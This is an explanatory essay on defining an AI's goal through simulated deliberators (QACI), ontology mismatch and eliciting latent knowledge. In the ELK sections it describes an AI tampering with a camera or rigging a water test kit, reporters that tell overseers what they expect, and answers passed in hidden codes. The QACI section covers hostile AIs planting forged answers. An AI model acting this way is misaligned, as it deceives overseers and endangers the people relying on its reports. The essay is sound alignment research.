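Leake distinguishes naive mislocations from adversarial ones. In a naive mislocation, the search picks out something irrelevant that happens to fit. Leake hopes that these errors will vary enough to roughly cancel out. If half the weight went to random texts that gave each action 0.5 on average, the village's scores would be about 0.52 for the well and 0.61 for the bottles, so their order would not change.

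The rough sketch treats this as a more serious problem. It warns that garbage could outweigh the genuine answers, and that arbitrary details of how the definition encodes programs could determine where most of the mass goes. If garbage had 99.9% of the weight, the bottles' lead would shrink from 0.175 to 0.000175, and a slight bias in the garbage could reverse it.

In an adversarial mislocation, somebody wants the search to go wrong. An AI on Earth or an alien AI might fill its surroundings with signed answers that served its own goals, hoping QACI would find those instead of the user's. These answers would parse and agree with one another.

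The main defence is to favour early answers. For each pair of programs f and g, the search keeps only the matching states that have the most mass in the question's future, and mass falls with the square of the number of steps. Other things being equal, an answer that appears after a week has about 52² = 2,704 times the mass of one that appears after a year.

A forger could make up for this by putting its answer somewhere easier to describe. Under the measure of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest, each bit saved in a program's description multiplies its mass by about four, so saving six bits would more than cancel the year's delay. The user's head start therefore helps only if the forger can't find a location that is simple enough to describe.

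The head start would also disappear if someone launched a dangerous AI during the imagined week, and Leake lists this among the problems still to solve. Another unsolved problem involves the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. An alien AI could fill a file with quantum noise, and some branch would contain an exact copy of the question or the observations. Leake wasn't sure whether this would let the alien AI capture the search, and wanted someone who knew more physics to look into it.

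### Averaging or bargaining

Even genuine answers may use different scales. Text A's scores for the well and the bottles differ by 0.2, while text B's differ by 0.8. The scores alone don't show whether text B's author thinks the choice matters four times as much or just likes extreme numbers.

The designers could rescale every scoring function so that its best action gets 1 and its worst gets 0. The well would then score 0.625 and the bottles 0.375, so the AI would build the well. But rescaling gives a trivial preference as much weight as a life-and-death one.

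Leake suggests other remedies, such as treating extreme ratings as less probable or giving each scoring function a fixed budget of votes. With a budget of 1, text A would give about 0.57 to the well and 0.43 to the bottles, and text B would still give 0.1 and 0.9. The bottles would win by about 0.61 to 0.39. A budget works less well when many strings of bits have the same effect. If a thousand commands would order the well, an author who likes them all equally must split the budget a thousand ways, while an author who wants the bottles can put the whole budget on one command.

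Averaging also gives authors a reason to exaggerate. An author who slightly prefers the bottles gains influence by scoring them 1 and the well 0. Worse, an author could give a high score to something the others dread and offer to lower it in return for concessions. Leake and Persson therefore consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, devised by a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

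Bargaining can favour a compromise that averaging rejects. Suppose the AI could also dig a smaller well and send some bottles, an option that scores 0.7 under text A and 0.6 under text B. Its average is 0.6625, less than the 0.7125 for bottles alone. In John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, the parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the outcome without an agreement is each text's lowest score, the compromise gains 0.1 under text A and 0.5 under text B, for a product of 0.05. The full well gains nothing under text B and bottles alone gain nothing under text A, so both products are 0 and Nash's solution selects the compromise.

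In Nash's bargain, a party can do better by threatening to make disagreement worse for the other side. Leake and Persson tentatively favor Rose because it is meant to resist such threats.

As long as the search might find forgeries, there is a strong reason to keep averaging rather than switch to Nash's bargaining rule. With averaging, a forger with a weight of 0.01 can't change any action's score by more than 0.01, whereas a forger included in a Nash bargain could block every option that gave it nothing, however small its weight.

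### Deliberation that never ends

Deliberators with unlimited computing power and no deadline might never return anything, because they could argue forever or start a program that loops. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, a participant described the goal as following the utility function that a program "would output if given enough time". But if the program never halts, there is no output to reason about. The designers can't rely on a general test for halting, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

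In Nesov's view, an abstract definition can specify a utility even if it isn't a program, so the designers could define the goal as the number the program returns if it halts, and 0 if it doesn't. This number always exists, even if nobody can compute it. An agent that gives the deliberators a 0.9 chance of finishing, and expects a value of 0.8 if they do, can value the well at 0.72.

The choice of default matters most when the deliberators return a single number. If their program simulates the agent, the agent's behaviour may affect whether the program halts. The agent has a reason to help the program halt if the default is 0, but would do best to keep it running forever if the default is 1.

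A program that computes a function over worlds may halt for some worlds and not for others, as in Demski's button example. If it searches an endless world for people without safe water and there are none, the search never halts, and a default of 0 would give one of the best worlds the lowest possible value.

Action scores are less sensitive to the default. If the deliberators never return a list, every action gets the same default score, so this case doesn't affect which action is best. The default can affect the choice only if they return a program that halts for some actions and not for others.

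QACI avoids much of the problem by limiting each deliberation to a fixed interval. The user can still create an endless chain by returning a formula that asks the original question again and evaluates the reply. QACI should treat such a text as one that fails to evaluate, and discard it. In Leake's networks, every chain must end because there are no loops and, since every question has the same length, only finitely many questions. If a hypothesis yields no usable answer, it adds nothing to any action's score.

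### QACI since 2023

Leake, in *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, said that other organisations would be buying time for Orthogonal's research when they restrained their AI systems. The 2023 survey estimated that QACI had about three full-time staff and at least $438,000 in resources, and named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funder. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed Leake and Persson, one publication from 2024, and $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023–4. The two amounts may not measure the same thing.

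Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has no entry for QACI among its theoretical projects, though it still covers other attempts to specify an AI's goal mathematically. This suggests that public work on QACI had largely stopped by the end of 2025. But the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry, and Orthogonal had planned from the start to be cautious about publishing ideas that could make AI more capable. Leake marked several of QACI's open problems "do not publish", including how to turn the one-shot AI into one that acts continuously. If the group worked on those problems in 2026, it may have kept the results private.

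## When the agent's model lacks the deliberators' concepts

An ontology mismatch can occur even if the answer is written in mathematics, as QACI requires, and even if the goal has an exact definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to settle what happiness or consent means. Arbital describes writing the agent's program as a very difficult open problem, even though the agent has unlimited computing power and never meets another agent like itself.

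The designers may be wrong about what diamond consists of. They can define a carbon atom by its nucleus of six protons, and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. Even if the designers know exactly what diamond is, they may have no idea how to find it in the agent's model.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every program that could be turning its actions into its sensory input. These programs only have to predict the input. One of them may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but the simulation could be in any format, and there is no general rule for working out an amount of diamond from an arbitrary program's code. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts well because it simulates a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the predictions.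 To count real diamonds, a utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilisation had already counted the diamonds.

Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could take over its own webcam and show itself pictures.

Arbital therefore considers a variant called AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are simulations of universes made of classical atoms, roughly as a physicist might have imagined them in 1900. Each atom has a type, such as 6 for carbon, and the utility function counts the type 6 atoms bonded to exactly four others of type 6. This function works in every world the agent can conceive of.

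Our universe doesn't consist of such atoms, but AIXI-atomic can't adopt quantum physics when experiments support it, because all its hypotheses describe atomic universes. The simplest explanation left is that it lives in an atomic universe where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

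Adding quantum hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to a quantum universe, where there are no atoms of type 6 for the function to count, so it returns 0 whatever happens. The agent gives the remaining 0.001 to the universe with the giant computer. A diamond factory has an expected utility of 0 because it would make nothing the function counts in either universe. An attempt to influence the computer's operators, with a 1% chance of producing a diamond worth 1, has an expected utility of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The agent therefore makes the attempt, just as it would if it were certain that the quantum universe didn't exist.

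### Who has to find the diamond

If the deliberators return a single number, their own program has to find the diamond. The agent's ontology hardly matters, because the agent only has to estimate the number and can do so in any terms. To cover physics they haven't thought of, the deliberators could simulate every possible program, but they would then need the same general rule that AIXI's designers lack. The deliberators have centuries to look for one, though the designers would never learn whether they had found it.

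If the deliberators output a function over worlds, the mismatch is in the function's domain. For example, the function might take descriptions of worlds in terms of atoms, while the agent's model uses quantum fields. Then either someone has to translate between the two, or the agent has to describe everything in terms of atoms, as AIXI-atomic does.

If the deliberators score actions, the agent doesn't need a concept of diamond, but the deliberators must understand what the actions do. For example, the deliberators might think that atoms can never change type, while the agent knows how stars turn helium into carbon. The agent could collect the carbon from one asteroid or start a fusion process that would eventually yield a thousand times as much. The deliberators believe the fusion plan would produce no carbon, so they score it 0 and the asteroid plan 0.5. The agent predicts both scores correctly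 and chooses the asteroid.

In the village case, the designers could have added the one missing fact, the groundwater survey, to the deliberators' input. Here the deliberators would have to learn nuclear physics. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that asking people to rank an AI's actions works only if they have enough processing power, an accurate model of the world, and a place in that model for the actions. Genetic engineering, in his example, might not have fit into a premodern thinker's model of the world. Unlimited computers give the deliberators the processing power, but not an accurate model or a place in it for the AI's actions.

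The deliberators can still benefit from the agent's skill at searching. *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, an essay on how an AI might learn human values, gives the example of a hard logic puzzle. A person who could never have solved it can check a solution an AI suggests. Similarly, the agent can find plans the deliberators would never have thought of, if their rule scores those plans correctly. But this arrangement wastes the agent's better predictions.

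One commenter on Arbital's page thought the whole problem came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, which nobody would try with human values. The commenter suggested that an indirect definition could start from perceptions instead, and the AI could then relearn what a programmer is under a new physics by the same mechanism it used the first time. This seems right about how a goal definition picks out the deliberators. Christiano's construction identifies them through a recording of what a person perceived and did, so nobody has to locate a person among the atoms. But the commenter's argument doesn't settle what happens when the deliberators return a function that the agent must apply to its own worlds.

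### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc (2011) made the first detailed proposal for carrying a utility function from one ontology to another, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagined an agent that learns classical physics from its programmers and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum ontology that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensory input, which it can describe in the same way under any physics. De Blanc rejected this because programmers want to change the world, and sensory input is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

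His solution is a translation map. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function on the states of O₀. A map φ from O₁ to O₀ gives, for each new state s, a probability φ(r | s) for each old state r that might correspond to it. The translated utility function is U ∘ φ, or

(U ∘ φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r),

where the sum runs over the old states. The map has to run from new to old because the agent makes its predictions in the new ontology and needs a value for each state it predicts. If a hydrologist's state corresponds to the council's "safe water" with probability 0.9 and to "no safe water" with probability 0.1, and these are worth 1 and 0, the hydrologist's state is worth 0.9.

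To choose φ, de Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both ontologies.

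De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models were identical except for the names, φ should match them exactly, and if they were nearly identical, it should come close. He therefore introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from O₀ to O₁, and required that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in O₁, the agent could translate its state into O₀ with φ, apply the old model's rule for that action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be as close as possible to O₁'s own.

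He measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)).

It is 0 if the two agree and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of the columns. The maps φ and φ⁻¹ should make the following total as small as possible:

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

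where both sums run over the actions. The first half measures how well the old model simulates the new one, and the second half measures the reverse. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the matrices. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells.

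De Blanc's program started from random maps and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total. It stopped at different solutions on different attempts. This is the best map from ten runs, with cells numbered from the left:

| Cell in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (probability 0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 |
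| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought stopping one step short of the end might be just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent had believed, but he considered any other answer counterintuitive.

The old model can't simulate the new one perfectly. Suppose the agent steps right from the middle cell of the new corridor. φ maps this cell to old cell 2 or old cell 3 with about equal probability, so in the old model the step leads to old cell 3 or old cell 4. Translated back into the new corridor, this gives the agent a probability of 0.36 of being in new cell 4, 0.50 of being at the right end and 0.14 of still being in the middle. The agent is actually certain to be in new cell 4, so this step adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total.

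The map back to the longer corridor, φ⁻¹, has to use probabilities. If it sent each of the four old cells to exactly one new cell, at least one of the five new cells would have no old cell mapped to it. The simulation would then assign probability 0 to arriving at that cell, even though some move does lead there, so the divergence would be infinite.

De Blanc observed that mapping from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. The loss doesn't show in his example because the goal concerns an end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old cells, the new corridor's middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5 and its fourth cell a utility of 1. The agent would go to the fourth cell, although it isn't clear that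 a person with the same goal would prefer it to the middle one.

### Weaknesses of the method

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he wanted to start work on the subject, not settle it. The method applies only to models with finitely many states and can't handle new sensors, new actions, time steps of a different length or continuous quantities. It also scales badly, because a model with 40 independent yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, and a map between two such models has about 10²⁴ entries.

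In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. Another thought it was premature to look for an algorithm when the choice of an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions.

The criterion also leaves out U. It weights every state of a model equally, so the best map may be slightly wrong about thousands of states that nobody cares about or badly wrong about the one the goal depends on.

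De Blanc's program also cannot separate states that behave alike. Suppose the old model distinguishes villagers who are happy from villagers who only smile, but no action or sensor in the model reveals the difference. Swapping the two states in φ and φ⁻¹ would leave every prediction the same, and so the total as well. The program might then give the utility of happiness to smiling. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that names not matter, since the two states differ only in name.

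These weaknesses become more serious when the old ontology belongs to a person and the new one to an AI. *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* considers this case. If U_H is the person's utility function and φ turns a history in the AI's ontology into probabilities for histories in the person's, the AI would use

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))].

The person's histories might record how much autonomy people have. The map φ should then take histories in which the AI manipulates people to histories in which people have little autonomy. If φ misses some form of manipulation, an AI that maximises U_AI has no reason to avoid it and may have a reason to use it. The essay concludes that φ would have to be very powerful and reliable, and that the prospects of getting such a map look poor.

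### Keeping one ontology forever

De Blanc's agent replaces one ontology with another. In October 2011, a participant in an online discussion of ontological crises objected that an agent whose prior and utility function share an ontology can never do this, because the prior contains every world the agent can ever believe in. Faced with surprising data, the agent will either become more and more confused or find some way to model the data in its original terms, and its utility function will still apply in either case.

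This matters for goal definitions because the deliberators might return a prior along with U, as the section on functions over worlds explained. An agent that uses both never has to translate anything, and no crisis can leave it without a goal. But the participant added that a utility function written by people may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. AIXI-atomic is an agent of this kind. It can always estimate how much diamond to expect, but the estimate is about diamond outside a computer that doesn't exist.

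Restricting a practical agent to one kind of description would also be inconvenient. As Arbital points out, a practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered any new physics, so the mismatch could arise early.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* sketched a more flexible arrangement. The agent has a permanent model in which its goal is defined, but the model leaves many probabilities open. In the village, the model might have two states, "safe water" and "no safe water", and specify only that a well provides safe water with a probability between 0.5 and 1. A detailed hypothesis about rocks and groundwater can have thousands of states, as long as it includes an interpretation map ι that assigns each of them to one of the two permanent states,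 and the resulting probability that a well provides safe water is between 0.5 and 1. If r gives the reward for each permanent state, the agent values a detailed state s at r(ι(s)).

This has the same form as de Blanc's U ∘ φ, but each hypothesis includes its own map from the start. The agent can learn any geology that fits the permanent model, and its goal will still apply. However, two hypotheses may describe the same geology and predict the same observations but differ on whether water with a trace of arsenic counts as safe. The agent can't use evidence to choose between them, so the choice depends on its prior. The reviewer acknowledged that such hypotheses raise a question about what the agent could learn.

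Arbital suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people know how to search, such as a network of causes and effects, in which a program can look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. The hope is that a good explanation of the world would already include diamond as a category, and that the program could find it again whenever the model changed. But a network can also represent the world by simulating another program, and the diamond would then be as hard to find as it is in AIXI.

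### Concepts with nothing behind them

All these methods assume that the deliberators' concepts have some counterpart in the agent's model. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine when a counterpart exists and what it is.

He starts from the fact that people's values depend on latent variables, the parts of a model that nobody observes directly. Someone can care whether a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. People also want their values to actually be satisfied, not just to believe they are. An AI that asked people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn that they dislike mass graves in the news, and then favour worlds in which the killing goes unreported.

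A latent variable may correspond to nothing. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to actually be happy. There are no ghosts, so nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate the wish. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis (Pärnpuu, 2016), discusses similar cases as "warrantless goals", such as the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister.

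An AI that wants to help such a person will make poor predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, it may have no variable for what the person cares about. Wentworth doesn't think all concepts are like ghosts, though. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict others. An alien with a completely different view of the world could notice this.

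Pärnpuu argues that the same name is used for several problems of very different difficulty. Some concepts reduce neatly to finer ones, some have many possible realisations, and some have no common measure with the new theory. The council's "well" might reduce to a hole with certain dimensions and a supply of water, whereas consent can be given by a vote, a signature or a nod, and no list of physical arrangements is likely to cover every case.

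Even a neat reduction can leave a question of value open. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon-12, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People know a good deal about chimpanzees' brains, which resemble human brains but have a smaller frontal cortex, yet they can't work out from this how much to care about chimpanzees. De Blanc's criterion would settle such cases by how well two models predict each other, which is a poor reason for counting a chimpanzee as a person or not.

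### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a concept in one reasoner's model is certain to have a counterpart in another's. The two reasoners, Alice and Bob, model the same environment but may use different latent variables. Here, Alice stands for the deliberators and Bob for the agent.

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities for two observable things, X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each model's latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent in that model given its latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Bob's latent variable can otherwise be anything.

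Alice's variable Λᴬ is a natural latent if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy means that Λᴬ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The theorem states that Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent. This function maps in the same direction as de Blanc's φ. If the deliberators have a utility function U on Λᴬ, and Λᴬ = f(Λᴮ), the agent can use U(f(Λᴮ)).

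If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ, they have that information in common. Λᴮ accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Λᴬ too. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for whatever it shares with the other. If Λᴬ has to be a function of Bob's variable in both cases, each observable must determine Λᴬ on its own.

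The village example shows what goes wrong without redundancy. Suppose the groundwater contains arsenic with probability 0.2 and supplies two pumps, and someone tests each pump once with a kit that is right 90% of the time. The presence of arsenic explains why the two results tend to agree, so it satisfies mediation. But it fails redundancy, because one result leaves about 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the arsenic, half of the original 0.72. An agent whose only latent variable was the result at the first pump could predict both results as well as the deliberators could, but its model would not settle whether the water contained arsenic. With a hundred independent tests at each pump, either set of results would almost certainly settle the question. Any model that fully explained why the two sets agreed would then have to contain the answer.

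The theorem also covers approximate cases. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ to within ε bits, and mediation is exact, then Λᴮ determines Λᴬ to within 2ε bits. With one test per pump, this limit is 0.73 bits, which is more than the original uncertainty, so the limit guarantees nothing. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a much tighter limit. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results almost always agree unless the coin is nearly fair. Here ε is about 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

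Another of their examples, a gas in a closed container, bears on de Blanc's agent with the thermostat. Once the gas has settled, the temperature can be determined from any fair-sized portion of it, and the details of two well-separated portions are nearly independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about the two portions and explains what they have in common, it must contain something very close to temperature, even if it has no term for atoms. The same is probably true of diamond, since either half of a large crystal is enough to identify the whole as diamond.

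Human values are a harder case. A natural latent doesn't always exist. Ghosts' happiness can't be one in any useful sense because it leaves no trace in either observable. A villager's happiness leaves traces, but it may not be a natural latent either, because the villager's face and diary may each reveal only part of it. The assumption of equal predictions may also fail, because people want a powerful agent partly to predict things they can't. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observables, so the agent can know far more about everything else, but it must divide the part of the world they agree on into the same two observables.

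They also point to evidence that minds often arrive at the same concepts, even though nothing guarantees it. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind, and researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. This evidence is encouraging for concepts like trees and temperature, but weaker for an agent that has worked out a new physics for itself, because today's networks learn largely from material that people produce.

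Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that some function maps the agent's variables to the deliberators', but it doesn't provide that function. Wentworth and Lorell note that the two parties would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

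## Translation by the deliberators or by the agent

De Blanc's translation map and the natural latents theorem both describe a fixed mathematical relation between two models. A goal definition wouldn't need such a relation if the deliberators or the agent translated between the models case by case. The deliberators could study the agent's hypothesis about the world and write their answer to suit it, or the agent could answer questions in the deliberators' terms.

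### Deliberators who inspect the hypothesis

In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the simulated user receives one hypothesis about the world and one action, and returns a function that scores the action. Each hypothesis is a program that takes no input and runs forever. The later version of QACI lets the user's formula examine the hypothesis instead.

Running a separate deliberation for each hypothesis makes the deliberators' task easier in one respect, because each group only has to find the water in one world. To return a single function for all possible worlds, they would need a general rule for finding water in any physics.

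That could still be very hard, because the program might not label anything as "village" or "water". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, compared a similar task to receiving the code of our own universe from aliens who simulate it, along with enough computing power to run it and a way to turn the results into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. Finding ourselves in it might take only a few years, and once people found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right.

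They also worked through a small example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The imaginary people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. These people don't know about cells, but they have learned to recognise a few objects, such as D, which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. Someone who had the program could watch a D go by, look at the cells underneath, and find the five-cell pattern known as a glider. That person would then look for gliders in a certain place to say whether a D will be there.

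For the village, the deliberators would have to do this with an entire universe. They could run the program and search it for data they already know, such as the recording of the original person. The structures that produced the data would be the person and the recording equipment. Similar structures nearby would probably be other people, and the deliberators could look for what those people drink. To test a guess about which substance is water, they could remove it and run the program again. If the supposed villagers went thirsty, the guess would be more plausible. Real scientists can't use this test because they can't rerun history, and the deliberators would need vast computing power to rerun a universe for every guess.

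The deliberators would still have to decide which tests were enough. Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with hoping that people would recognise the right correspondence when they saw it. They wanted a description of how people would recognise it in any model, but didn't have one. The hypothesis also comes from outside the deliberation. If it contains a superintelligent civilisation, it may contain messages for anyone who inspects it, and these could deceive the deliberators in the same way that siren worlds could deceive people who look at them.

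The agent has to predict what the deliberators would find. This may be easier than finding it from scratch, because the agent operates among people who talk about water and drink it. It can expect the deliberators to settle on the substance these people call water.

Another problem arises if the agent's working model isn't among the hypotheses that the deliberators see. The QACI sketch includes only programs, so it leaves out any universe that no program can simulate. A practical agent may also use a patchwork of models, one for rivers and another for markets, that doesn't describe a whole universe. The patchwork does no harm if the agent uses it only to predict what the deliberators would write about the listed hypotheses. But every listed hypothesis could be wrong about something important. Suppose they all imply that groundwater stays where it is, while the agent's own model correctly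 predicts that arsenic will seep in from the next valley within ten years. The deliberators find clean water in all the listed worlds and score the well 1 and the bottles 0.6. Because the agent's goal, like AIXI-atomic's, concerns worlds it doesn't believe in, it drills the well, which has the higher score, even though it expects the well to poison the village.

### An agent that answers questions

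In the second approach, the deliberators ask the agent whether the village will have safe water, and it answers, so they don't need to see its model. The difficulty is getting the agent to tell them what it knows, a problem Christiano and colleagues called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI takes the actions that lead to the best-looking video, which might include tampering with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the resulting video correctly, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

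The desired reporter is a direct translator. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A direct translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and converts them into one of the person's categories. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

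In the village, people judge the water with a test kit, and the agent may be able to rig it.

| What happens | What the kit shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water is clean | Clean | Safe | Safe |
| The water contains arsenic | Arsenic | Not safe | Not safe |
| The water contains arsenic and the agent has rigged the kit | Clean | Not safe | Safe |

People can label only cases they understand, such as those in the top two rows, and both reporters answer those correctly. If someone mistakenly labels a case like the one in the bottom row "safe", training will even favour the human simulator. With a direct translator, building the well has an expected utility of 0.8, and rigging the kit adds nothing. With a human simulator, building the well and rigging the kit together have an expected utility of 1, so the agent will do both.

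More knowledgeable labellers would help, but perhaps not enough. Christiano and colleagues considered having people adopt whatever model of the world made the best predictions. In the worst case, nothing in that model would correspond to a diamond or a robber in any familiar way, and the people who adopted it could use it to label only the observations themselves. Christiano and colleagues called the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification" and treated it as a central part of ELK.

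They also looked for ways to make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator when both reporters answer every training question correctly. One idea was to reward simplicity, since a translator needs only the definitions of some concepts, while a human simulator needs a model of everything a person believes. But the definitions may be long. In the Game of Life, a translator has to store every cell of the pattern behind each object, while a human simulator has to store only how the object behaves, so the human simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

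Another idea was to reward reporters for answering before the predictor has finished computing. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, but a human simulator seems to need the final video. The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter rewarded for answering early can answer "safe" at that point.

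In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The center also published counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal. The most popular kind was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could pass information to the second AI in a code, for example through its answers to questions that people can't check. Another proposal was to penalise reporters for giving very different answers when the predictor's state had barely changed, because a human simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes just fast enough to escape the camera. This fails if the predictor stores its beliefs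 as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to questions that already mean something to people and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood the situation. Under this restriction, which they called narrow elicitation, the agent doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

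For example, people might believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the AI should not say that miasma was present, even if people would blame it. Miasma differs from Wentworth's ghosts, which correspond to nothing. But people's idea of miasma is so poor that Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about it as a convincing failure of ELK.

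In another example, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Whether the result counts as a strawberry is unclear, and the AI doesn't have to decide, but it should be able to say how the object got there. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the object by methods that nobody understands, it can say that the atoms came together by chance or that something beyond human understanding happened, but it must not say that somebody picked the strawberry from a plant.

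The same test applies to people. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7, the AI may call the answer random, since people have no better explanation of such choices. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stores such facts, the AI must not say that he learned the answer at school.

Critics of the 2021 report doubted that a reporter could respect these limits without knowing a lot about human values. They imagined a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ would be in good order, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter asked whether the dog is healthy would have to know that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds, and that moving either of them is harmless.

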